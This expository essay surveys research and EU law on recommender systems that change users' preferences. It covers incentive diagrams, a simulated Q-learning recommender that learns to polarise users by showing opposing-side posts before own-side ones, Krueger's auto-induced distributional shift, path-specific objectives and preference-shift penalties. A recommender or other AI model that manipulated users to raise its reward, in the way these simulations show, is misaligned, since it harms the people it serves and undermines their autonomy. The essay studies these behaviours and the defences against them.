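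*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) defines this idea formally, and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the definition. A diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if and only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through that variable to a reward. The second route passes through tomorrow's preferences, so an incentive to change them is possible, though whether changing them would increase the reward depends on the specific numbers.

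Suppose, using invented figures, that each slate holds one video, and a user clicks on cooking videos with probability 0.5 and on angry political videos with probability 0.4. Watching one political video raises her chance of clicking on later ones to 0.55. Over three slates, showing only cooking gives 1.5 expected clicks, and so does showing only politics (0.4 + 0.55 + 0.55). Over ten slates, cooking gives 5 and politics gives 5.35. Showing politics loses 0.1 of a click on the first slate and gains 0.05 on each later one, so it gets more clicks overall whenever more than two slates follow the first. A system that plans further ahead can therefore gain clicks from smaller changes in the user.

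David Krueger and colleagues showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that such an incentive can arise even if the system never plans ahead. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the population it serves, either by attracting users who are easier to predict or by making existing users more predictable. In their simulation, many recommenders learn to predict immediate clicks, and an outer process periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A recommender whose users have become predictable scores well and gets copied, so the outer process rewards changes to users that the individual recommenders were not trained to seek. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real platforms may create similar pressure when engineers repeatedly retrain models and adjust their settings to increase profits.

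### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies these diagrams to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward over time. The paper calls user tampering "learnable" if the training set-up is one in which the system could increase its reward by changing the user's preferences or opinions. A trained system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. The second definition is close to the test that Pepp and her co-authors propose, because both depend on whether the effect on the user helps to explain the ranking.

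In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The simulation has five training users. The "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. The "moderate left" user starts with probabilities of 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing posts. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user starts with probabilities of 0.4 for centrist posts and 0.2 for the others.

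In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, posts can change users in one way. When a left- or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, her probability of clicking on her own side's posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. They based this on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and then ran 10,000 test episodes for each user. With left- and right-wing users, its recommendations fell into three phases:

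1. In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it tried different sources and found out which side the user was on.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended the opposing side's posts, although the user seldom clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly recommended posts from the user's own side, which she was now more likely to click on.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user right-wing posts for a quarter of the episode loses about two clicks. If this raises her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the maximum of 0.75, she will click on about 11 of the last 15 instead of six. The recommender mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist, whom it had no way to polarise. The three phases also appeared with users who had not been part of the training.

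A simpler method recommended sources at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck with whichever had earned the most clicks per recommendation. It earned only slightly less total reward than the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their recommender kept arriving at the polarising strategy over several rounds of training when a safer one was nearly as good. The result is also rather encouraging, since a platform might be able to avoid such a strategy without losing much engagement.

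The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can discover and use an opportunity to change people without anyone programming it to. The simulation can't show how often such opportunities arise in real feeds, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built this one in themselves. They also used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy, whereas large platforms use deep neural networks, which might miss it.

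### Four features of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation by four features: an incentive for the system to change people, intent, covertness and harm. The main definitions differ on all four. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective, which doesn't assume that the system has a mind.

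| Account | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: manipulation | Not required | Required | Required | Must exploit a vulnerability |
| Noggle: manipulation | Not required | Required | Not required | Must aim at worse thinking or feeling, by the manipulator's standards |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans: exploiting user tampering | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
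| Graff: wrongful influence | Not required | Not required | Not required | Must predictably put autonomy at risk |

An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it, and an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance. Requiring intent rules out such accidents, but there is no agreed way to detect it. One proposal is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. If a recommender switches methods whenever the old one stops influencing users, its influence is probably not accidental.

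A definition of manipulation that leaves out harm is very broad. A tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises earns its reward by changing what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. Under the definition of user tampering, it could count as tampering with its students. So could a recommender that a user has asked to get her interested in mathematics. But including harm means deciding which changes in people are bad, and a platform's staff, its users and a government may disagree about that, especially in politics.

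Carroll and colleagues suggest letting users judge. A platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, take their answers into account, and later ask whether they approve of any change. This would make freedom from manipulation close to a stated preference. It would also involve the same conflict of interest as reflection prompted by a platform.

No definition handles every case well. Incentives are the most useful of the four features for engineers, because they can change what a system is rewarded for.

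### Ranking for the next click only

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to train the ranking to maximise only the immediate response to each slate. In the earlier example, the system would show cooking videos every time, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4 and later clicks don't count. Its recommendations could still change what the user prefers tomorrow, but that would no longer affect what the system is trained to maximise. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender cannot make someone addicted in a single step, whereas one that plans over many steps could try.

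A system with a short horizon can still exploit people in the moment. Sensational headlines and angry posts get clicks straight away, so ranking for the next click tends to promote them. Platforms have been moving towards longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. The experiments at Facebook and YouTube suggested that a ranking that looks better over weeks can look worse over years, and vice versa. Shortening the horizon to prevent slow manipulation may therefore increase manipulation that works immediately.

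The time horizon also has to be short throughout the company, including when it chooses which models to keep. Krueger's simulation shows that selecting between models can bring back the incentive to manipulate users. If a team ranks for immediate clicks but keeps whichever model leads to the highest retention after six months, the whole process optimises for six-month retention, even though no single model does.

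### Valuing a slate as if it had not changed the user

A second remedy keeps the long horizon but removes the value of changing the user from the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective, because it counts the effects of a decision along some paths in the diagram and ignores its effects along others. Write U for the total reward, a for the slate and Z(a) for the user's later preferences if she sees that slate. An ordinary long-horizon system maximises

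E[U(a, Z(a))]

The path-specific version chooses some default slate, d, and maximises

E[U(a, Z(d))]

The system therefore values each slate using the preferences the user would have developed after the default. If those preferences would have stayed the same in the ten-slate example, the system values political videos at 0.4 per slate, for a total of 4, and chooses cooking, which totals 5. It can still plan ahead in other ways, such as serving the user well so that she comes back.

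Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long path and earns 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, this second agent takes the short path.

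A recommender of this kind could also respond when a user's tastes change because of her friends or job. Kasirzadeh and Evans worry that a system built on a frozen model of someone's preferences would serve her badly if she developed an interest in politics on her own. A system can avoid this by updating its estimate of her current preferences before each decision and ignoring only the changes that the new slate would cause. It would still need to detect what she now likes.

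The designer also has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed: simulate a baseline policy that the designer trusts, assume a rule for how tastes normally change, or hold current tastes fixed. They tested all three in a version of Krueger's simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see, and that those who get good recommendations visit more often.

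All three versions reduced the change in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. As intended, changes in users' loyalty to the service stayed about the same. By contrast, a remedy from Krueger's work, which moves recommenders between groups of users during training, slowed the change in preferences at first but increased it later.

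### Why influence remains when the incentive is gone

Preferences still changed under every version of the path-specific objective. They even changed somewhat when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users became more interested in anything they saw. An accurate recommender speeds up the change because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

The same problem arises in the invented example if another user already clicks on political videos with probability 0.6 and on cooking videos with probability 0.5. Both remedies would recommend politics because it suits her present tastes, and each video may strengthen those tastes. She could end up just as absorbed in angry politics as if a system had planned it. The path-specific objective also responds to her new preferences the next time, even if the system's own earlier slates caused them.

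Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if what it protects is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it at random. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable, since most people already live with influences from many directions. But they also describe a case in which beliefs would not be stable, where the content a person finds most interesting, given her current views, happens to be the content that would radicalise her.

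Path-specific objectives are hard to use outside a simulation. They need a causal model of how slates affect people, and experiments alone can't generally identify the relevant effects over more than one step. Someone must also decide which parts of a person the system may try to influence. Farquhar and colleagues protected preferences but not loyalty, assuming there is nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. A critic of compulsive use might want to protect both.

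Removing the incentive to manipulate users addresses much of the objection to being used as a means to a company's ends, even if some influence remains. If the objection is to the preference change itself, the ranking would also need to limit or penalize such changes directly.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025. The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that generates recommendations, so Article 5 can apply to a ranking as well as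 the interface around it.

It is hard to show that a ranking is "purposefully" manipulative and does enough harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which commented on a draft, proposed interpreting "purposefully" through incentive, intent and covertness, with intent understood as a systematic pattern of behaviour rather than a human-like plan. The final wording covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) adds that one could attribute an intention to an AI system based on what its designers intended or what effects were foreseeable. It gives the example of a recommender with a built-in incentive to make users more predictable, and argues that years lost to mindless scrolling can add up to significant harm. A court might agree, but it would be difficult to prove that a particular ranking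 caused the loss.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has applied to platforms generally since February 2024. Because it regulates the "online interface", it clearly covers misleading buttons and menus, including the feed menu in the Dutch case against Meta. It is much less certain whether it covers the order of the posts. A ranked list is arguably part of how a platform organises its interface, but the article does not mention ranking. The article also excludes practices already covered by EU consumer and data protection law.

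The European Commission's cases against addictive design cover more of the ranking. They rely on Articles 34 and 35 of the same Act, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including those from recommender design. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate users. This approach is close to Graff's view that exposing people to a foreseeable and avoidable risk is wrong in itself.

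In February 2026, the Commission objected to TikTok's personalised recommender as well as its infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools. In July, the Commission reached similar findings about Facebook and Instagram, which also covered personalised recommendation algorithms, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

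On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued a further preliminary finding against TikTok, which concerned the ranking itself. It objected that the "For You" feed responds to interest in sadness, isolation or body image by recommending more of the same, creating "rabbit holes". Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

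The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls more accessible (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). These changes would move the feed from revealed towards stated preferences. Dropping viewing time would remove a signal that mixes deliberate and impulsive watching, but it wouldn't stop repeated recommendations from changing what users ask for. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 per cent of TikTok's annual revenue.

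TikTok already uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing a long series of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, observes that TikTok does not state in its risk report how much repetition this constraint on its ranking allows. TikTok supports its assessment of the remaining risk partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules. Isola points out that these figures do not measure repeated exposure to videos that are within the rules. A better test would measure how often users still receive harmful sequences and how long the sequences last.

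The Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would blacklist certain dark patterns and require an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Isola's examples of such features, autoplay and infinite scroll, are part of the interface. Switching them off would give a user more chances to stop watching, but the same ranking could still choose her next video. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), so it does not yet bind any platform.

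## Limiting how far the ranking changes what users want

A recommender with no incentive to manipulate its users can still change their tastes. Under another conception of autonomy, a recommender should not move a user's preferences far from where they would otherwise have gone, whatever its incentives.

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, whatever its cause. Tastes also shift as people get older, make friends and get bored, so the limit should cover only the recommender's share of the change. Isolating that share requires comparison with a baseline policy, which represents how the user's preferences would have developed otherwise. Most difficulties with this conception come from choosing the baseline.

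### The case for caution

If a feed turned a keen gardener into someone who cared only about celebrity feuds, and she watched as many videos as before, the platform's engagement figures would show no problem. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) object in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that current systems in effect give every preference shift a value of zero.

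It is hard to say what the value should be instead, because nobody has a list of the changes that are good for people, and a company that wrote one would be deciding what its users should become. Carroll and colleagues propose naming a few "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and flagging any policy whose effects differ greatly from these.

They acknowledge that no such list is complete, so the method will flag some harmless changes and some good ones. These errors may be acceptable when one ranking affects millions of people and nobody knows how to reverse its effects. Unlike the reflective conception, this approach also doesn't require the platform to know what each user would endorse.

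### Predicting how a new ranking would change people

A platform would want to know about these effects before it introduced a new policy. It can't observe preferences, only the slates it showed and what people chose from them. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x, and multiply the lists as in CTRL-Rec to get the item's value to her, x·u. Their method has four steps:

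1. Collect records of the slates that earlier policies showed and the item each user chose.
2. Train a neural network that reads a user's history and estimates her next preferences as a probability distribution.
3. Use a "choice model", a formula that turns preferences into the chances of picking each item, to predict her choice from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the real choices.
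4. To test a new policy, let it produce a slate, simulate the user's choice, add both to her history and repeat. The average of many runs shows how her preferences would probably develop.

The network has no direct data on users' preferences, so it relies on the choice model to connect them with behaviour. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows this model. Without an assumption of this kind, the same record of choices could equally well come from someone with strong tastes who chooses erratically or someone with weak tastes who chooses consistently.

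A simulation that starts today also includes any effects of earlier rankings on the user in its baseline. The method therefore has a second version, which uses her later choices to estimate what she wanted at the start, then simulates a different policy from that point. In tests, these estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forward predictions.

### Scoring each choice by three sets of preferences

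Write u(π) for the preferences a user develops under policy π, u(safe) for those she would have developed through safe shifts, and x for the item she chooses under π. The distance between the two sets of preferences is

D(u(π), u(safe)) = Σ E[x·u(π) − x·u(safe)]

where the sum runs over the time steps. The distance is large when she chooses items that she would not have valued if her preferences had changed only in safe ways.

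Carroll and colleagues use two versions of u(safe). One is her initial preferences, u(0), held fixed. The other is u(rnd), the preferences she would have developed if a recommender had shown her random slates. They subtract both distances from total engagement:

maximise Σ E[x·u(π)] − ν₁D(u(π), u(0)) − ν₂D(u(π), u(rnd))

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each distance counts. Since x·u(π) also appears inside both distances, one can collect the terms and rescale, which gives

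maximise Σ E[x·u(π) + ν₁′ x·u(0) + ν₂′ x·u(rnd)]

If ν₁ and ν₂ are both 1/3, the new weights are both 1, as in the experiments. The system then scores every choice three times: by the preferences it has induced, by those the user started with, and by those she would have had under random slates. Because this is a penalty and not a hard limit, enough extra engagement can still outweigh a large shift in her preferences.

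### The simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so they could compare its estimates with the users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people. In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as her preferences, 0 if it is at a right angle to them and −1 if it points the opposite way. Most users' preferences start near 130°.

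The simulated users drift towards whatever preferences would make their feed more rewarding, an idea adapted from an economic model by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. If a slate contains mostly one kind of item, the user expects more of the same and starts to prefer it, because liking those items would make the expected feed more rewarding.

Carroll and colleagues also made users choose more consistently around 80° and 270° on the circle. Users there more reliably pick the items they value most, which raises engagement, so both places act as attractors. The effect is stronger at 270°, so a system that maximises engagement can gain by moving users there, even though they started 140° away. Carroll and colleagues created this opportunity on purpose, and they say that not every real setting will have one.

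Suppose a user's preferences start at 130° and the system moves them to 270°, whereas random slates would have moved them to 80°. She then picks an item that matches her current preferences perfectly. The item scores 1 by those preferences, −0.77 by her initial ones and −0.98 by the ones she would have had under random slates, for a total of −0.75. If her preferences had stayed at 130° and she had picked an item there, the scores would be 1, 1 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64.

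### Results

The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each and used 7,500 to train the user model and the rest to check it. The model predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

The main comparison of recommenders used the true rules instead of the learned model for both training and scoring. Short-horizon systems maximised only the immediate score, while long-horizon systems planned ahead. The figures are averages over 1,000 trajectories, and the published totals differ slightly from the column sums because of rounding.

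| Chosen items scored by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-slate preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system got the most engagement by driving users into one region of the circle. The items they eventually chose had an average value of zero according to their initial preferences. The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction but less far, which supports the view that ranking for the next click does not prevent influence.

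With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept people much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Compared with the ordinary short-horizon system, the loss is only about 8 per cent. The penalised short-horizon system had higher engagement than its unpenalised counterpart, though the researchers call its behaviour "somewhat arbitrary".

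The totals judge the systems by the same sum that the penalised ones were trained to maximise, so a high score shows that a system can learn to respect the penalty, but not that the changes it avoided were bad for anyone. The measured "distance" from users' initial preferences was also negative under the penalised long-horizon system, because the chosen items suited those preferences better than users' current ones (6.21 against 5.28). The objective rewards a system for serving a user's initial preferences, which goes further than leaving her preferences unchanged.

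### What the method has to assume

A real platform would not know the rules by which preferences change, so the researchers also trained long-horizon systems on the learned user model, then scored them using the true rules. The penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked.

The learned model was less reliable at measuring the problem. It estimated a total of 15.15 for the penalised system, which is close to the true figure, but 7.17 for the unpenalised one, which is more than twice the true figure. Most of the error was in the random-slate score, which it estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. It ranked the two systems correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the one that changed people more, and an accurate warning is most important for that system.

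Even in these tests, the researchers assumed they knew the users' choice model. When they used a moderately wrong model, the preference estimates stayed fairly accurate, but they got worse as the error grew. A platform could detect a wrong choice model because it predicts choices less well. Unlike real users, who can close the app, the simulated users had to pick something from every slate.

No real users took part at any stage. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to change in more complex ways, partly through people's beliefs about the world, and expect that modeling them will take more data. They also note that "preferences" in their model means whatever explains a person's next choice, which may not be what she wants in the long term. A limit on changes to these preferences would protect a guilty pleasure as much as a considered interest.

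### Initial preferences as a baseline

A system that scored items only by a user's initial preferences would still recommend prank videos to a 25-year-old who joined the site for them at 17. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline and say they don't want a system that actively keeps people the same.

A fixed starting point can also make the system work against preference changes that come from the rest of a user's life. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on limiting AI systems' side effects, describes a similar "interference problem", in which an agent that compares the world with its initial state has a reason to resist changes it did not cause. If a user's new partner gets her interested in opera, a feed that uses only her initial preferences would keep treating opera as something she doesn't like.

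*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the initial preferences of a man who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

The choice of starting date also matters. If a platform treats this month's preferences as the initial ones, it protects any changes its earlier rankings made to what users want. The backward estimates could help with this, but only as far back as the platform's records go.

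### Random slates as a baseline

Random slates approximate a more attractive ideal. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user who could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they use random slates, which at least remove the recommender's own choices.

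A year of random slates is an artificial condition. The simulation spreads content evenly around the circle, but on a real platform a random slate would consist mostly of whatever people upload most. A user would rarely see posts from the friends and channels she had chosen to follow, and would probably leave within days.

Random slates also change people, and in the simulation they moved users from 130° towards the attractor at 80°. Under this measure, a drift to 80° therefore counts as safe and a drift to 270° as suspect, although both result from tendencies that the researchers gave the users. One defence is that the recommender is responsible only for the drift to 270°. That seems a fair way to assign responsibility, but it does not show that users are better off at 80°.

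Carroll and colleagues describe their answer to such objections as "hedging our bets". They combine both baselines with engagement so that no single flawed measure decides the ranking, and they don't claim that either baseline captures what is good for users. This helps where the flaws differ. For example, the random-slate term allows for some growing up, which the initial-preference term forbids. Combining the measures doesn't help with a change that depends on good recommendations, such as a taste for jazz acquired through a well-chosen series of albums, because neither baseline contains that change.

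In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues accept that a system tied to natural shifts in preferences can't help people improve more than they would have without it. Such a system can also still influence people in ways they don't want. The paper adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who longs to be a poet but would come to hate the life. A system that served the preferences he would naturally have had would encourage him to become a poet, and he would end up wishing it hadn't. Adding a strict ban on influence avoids this, but in most of the paper's examples the ban allows the system only to do nothing.

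A feed also has no obvious way of doing nothing, since it must put some item first. The 2024 paper advises special caution where inaction is hard to define. That is sensible, but an engineer can't work out from it what to simulate.

### Changes that users welcome

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. Measuring how far a user's preferences have moved from a baseline isn't enough to tell these apart. A user who asks her feed to get her interested in birdwatching and another who slides into watching gambling clips may end up equally far from what they would otherwise have wanted.

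Carroll and colleagues reply that a large distance is a reason to investigate a policy, and that some flagged policies will turn out to be safe. This is a good reply if the platform uses the distance to evaluate rankings, because a team could simulate a new ranking, notice an unusual shift and find out whether users would welcome it. It is weaker when the distance is part of the objective, because the penalty then applies automatically and nobody investigates. A platform could reduce the problem by exempting changes that fit a user's meta-preferences, if it knew them.

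Staying close to the baseline can also be the less cautious option. Kanwal and Tran point out that comparison with no intervention is not enough when a person's existing path already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, a feed can pass this test without helping a teenager who is developing an eating disorder.

They propose letting the baseline depend on the setting. In education, for instance, the baseline could be a human tutor's influence, so a maths app would be allowed to change its students about as much as good teaching would. Somebody still has to decide how a good tutor behaves, and it is not clear who the tutor's equivalent would be for an entertainment feed.

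### Naming harms instead of safe changes

Another approach accepts that nobody can list the good changes but tries to list some bad ones. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that never recommends harmful items. Users can still reject its slate and look for something themselves, on the platform or elsewhere. The chance that a user chooses something harmful is then

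(1 − chance she accepts a recommendation) × harmful share of what she picks for herself

If the user's tastes are fixed, the second factor is fixed too, and the platform can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that ordinary engagement ranking is then optimal no matter how heavily the objective penalises harm, so adding the penalty doesn't change the ranking.

The result no longer holds if recommendations affect tastes. Suppose a user accepts recommendations 80 per cent of the time and finds her own videos the other 20 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of what she finds for herself is harmful, her risk is 1 per cent. A more exciting slate that raises acceptance to 90 per cent would halve that risk if her tastes stayed the same. But if the slate gradually raises the harmful share of what she finds for herself to 15 per cent, her risk becomes 1.5 per cent. A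 system must account for this change in her tastes to identify the more exciting slate as worse.

Chee and colleagues tested policies that do this in a simulation based on MovieLens film ratings, using IMDb's parental guidance to decide which films counted as harmful. Their policies did up to 77 per cent better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. This method interferes less with welcome change because it lets people develop in any direction that avoids the listed harms. But it doesn't protect against a change that nobody thought to list, which was the reason for flagging unexplained shifts.

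### Comparing feeds instead of preferences

A regulator could compare feeds instead of estimating users' preferences. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes that a platform's filtered feed stay close to a "baseline feed", such as a chronological timeline of the accounts a user follows. Two feeds count as close if they would have similar effects on the user's decisions. An auditor can check this without seeing the algorithm's code or anyone's private data.

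This baseline arguably represents the user better than random slates do, because she chose whom to follow. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that it also reproduces her poor choices. If she follows conspiracy theorists, the filtered feed has to contain conspiracy theories. The platform may also have recommended some of those accounts to her.

A chronological feed is also an imperfect point of comparison. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. The two differ in which posts they draw on as well as how they rank them, and what a user does in one may affect what she sees in the other.

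Users may also limit how much recommendations influence them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who have an "innate" opinion and sometimes ignore recommendations to avoid drifting too far from it. If many people did this, platforms would have less need to set a limit themselves. But people can resist only drift they notice, and slow changes are easy to miss.

### Attempts with real interaction data

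To apply the 2022 method to a real platform, researchers would need records of what people saw and chose under varied policies. In the simulated data, the user model had plenty of evidence about the baseline it was supposed to predict, because about 40 per cent of the slates were the same even mix of content that the random recommender shows.

Real records contain much less random exposure. The KuaiRand dataset includes videos that the platform inserted at random, but *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that its viewing histories still come from the ordinary recommended feed. Data like this can show how people react to a random video, but not what they would want after months of random slates.

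The records may not even show which slates people saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, had daily lists of the articles the system ranked for each user. It could not establish which of them appeared on the user's screen, or whether a recommendation came before or after a click on the same day.

Studies of real users have measured changes in people's tastes and in what they encounter, but none of the work described here compares people's preferences under a recommender with those they would have had under a baseline. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracks changes in readers' tastes, such as a sharp fall in one person's interest in children's books. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), that paper deals mainly with shifts that have outside causes. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023),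 which examines Amazon's book recommendations, reports that most earlier empirical work on preference manipulation used MovieLens. One such study found that the variety of films users encountered fell slightly over time, and fell less among those who followed the recommendations.

Language models can also simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender offered 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and they tended to rate those genres higher as they scrolled, especially after 20 pages. This resembles a known effect of repeated exposure in people, but the researchers say it needs further validation.

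A long experiment would be more convincing than any simulation. A platform could randomly assign some users to a baseline feed for a year, then compare what they want with what everyone else wants. This is feasible with a chronological feed, since Twitter kept a group of users on one for years. Few people would put up with random slates for that long, so a chronological baseline is more practical, even though the user's follows and the platform's past suggestions have shaped it.

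## Keeping options open: range, reachability and empowerment

A feed could leave a user's tastes unchanged and still limit how she can act on them. Under the options-first conception, a ranking respects her autonomy if she can still reach a good range of items through her own actions, whether or not she ever looks for them.

### An adequate range of options

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave this idea its best-known form in *The Morality of Freedom*. He thought autonomy needs appropriate mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options, as Davradou and Wood (2000) explain in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*.

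Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. As Wall tells the story in *Autonomy and Options*, nobody pushed or tricked the man, but he can't lead his life on his own terms because only trivial choices remain. Wall also imagines someone who happens to have the life she wants but has had no control over it. A feed that perfectly predicted what a user wanted but did not respond to anything she did would put her in a similar position.

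Under Raz's demanding test of adequacy, people need options over a lifetime that let them exercise all the capacities they have an innate drive to use, such as imagination and affection, and to decline to develop any of them. No video service has to provide all of these options. Wall discusses a narrower proposal that protects choices about work, relationships and politics but not choices between dishes on a menu. By that standard, a narrow feed matters most where people depend on it for news, jobs or partners.

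Ranking can put items out of a user's reach even when they all remain in the catalogue and open to search, because people can search only for things they know about or can describe. Browsing may not help much either. *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems* (2015) simulated people who moved through two catalogues by following links from each item to the ones recommended beside it. Under realistic constraints, none of the networks that standard algorithms produced was navigable, though simple ways of diversifying the links improved the results.

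### Measuring what a user can reach

Reachability is the degree to which a user's own actions can bring a given item into her recommendations. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, pose it as a problem for each user and item:

minimise cost(r, r₀) over the ratings r that the user could give

subject to: the system recommends the item when her ratings are r

Here r₀ is her present ratings. The cost is how far she would have to depart from them or, for items she hasn't rated, from the ratings the system predicts. If no ratings satisfy the second line, she can't reach the item. Dean and colleagues use "recourse" for the share of unseen items that a user can reach, and "availability" for the share of the catalogue that at least one user can reach.

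Many recommenders choose partly at random, so Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability:

ρ*(u, i) = the maximum, over the actions a open to user u, of P(the system recommends item i after a)

They also compare this with the item's current probability. The ratio, called "lift", measures how much difference the user's actions can make. Neither paper predicts what people will do, so a low score reflects the system's design rather than its users' habits.

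### Three films and one rating

Both papers apply the measure to matrix factorisation. This method learns a list of numbers for each user and each item from past ratings, then predicts a new rating by multiplying the two lists, as CTRL-Rec does.

Suppose the lists have two entries, for suspense and factual content, and the user's list p is (3, 1). Three items she has not seen, a thriller (1, 0), a documentary (0, 1) and a docudrama (0.5, 0.5), have scores of 3, 1 and 2. The system picks one of the three, each with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). A higher β favours the top score more strongly, and here β is 1.

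Before it picks, she can rate one other film from 1 to 5. If she gives a rating r to a film with the list q, the system changes her list to

p + 0.75 × (r − p·q) × q

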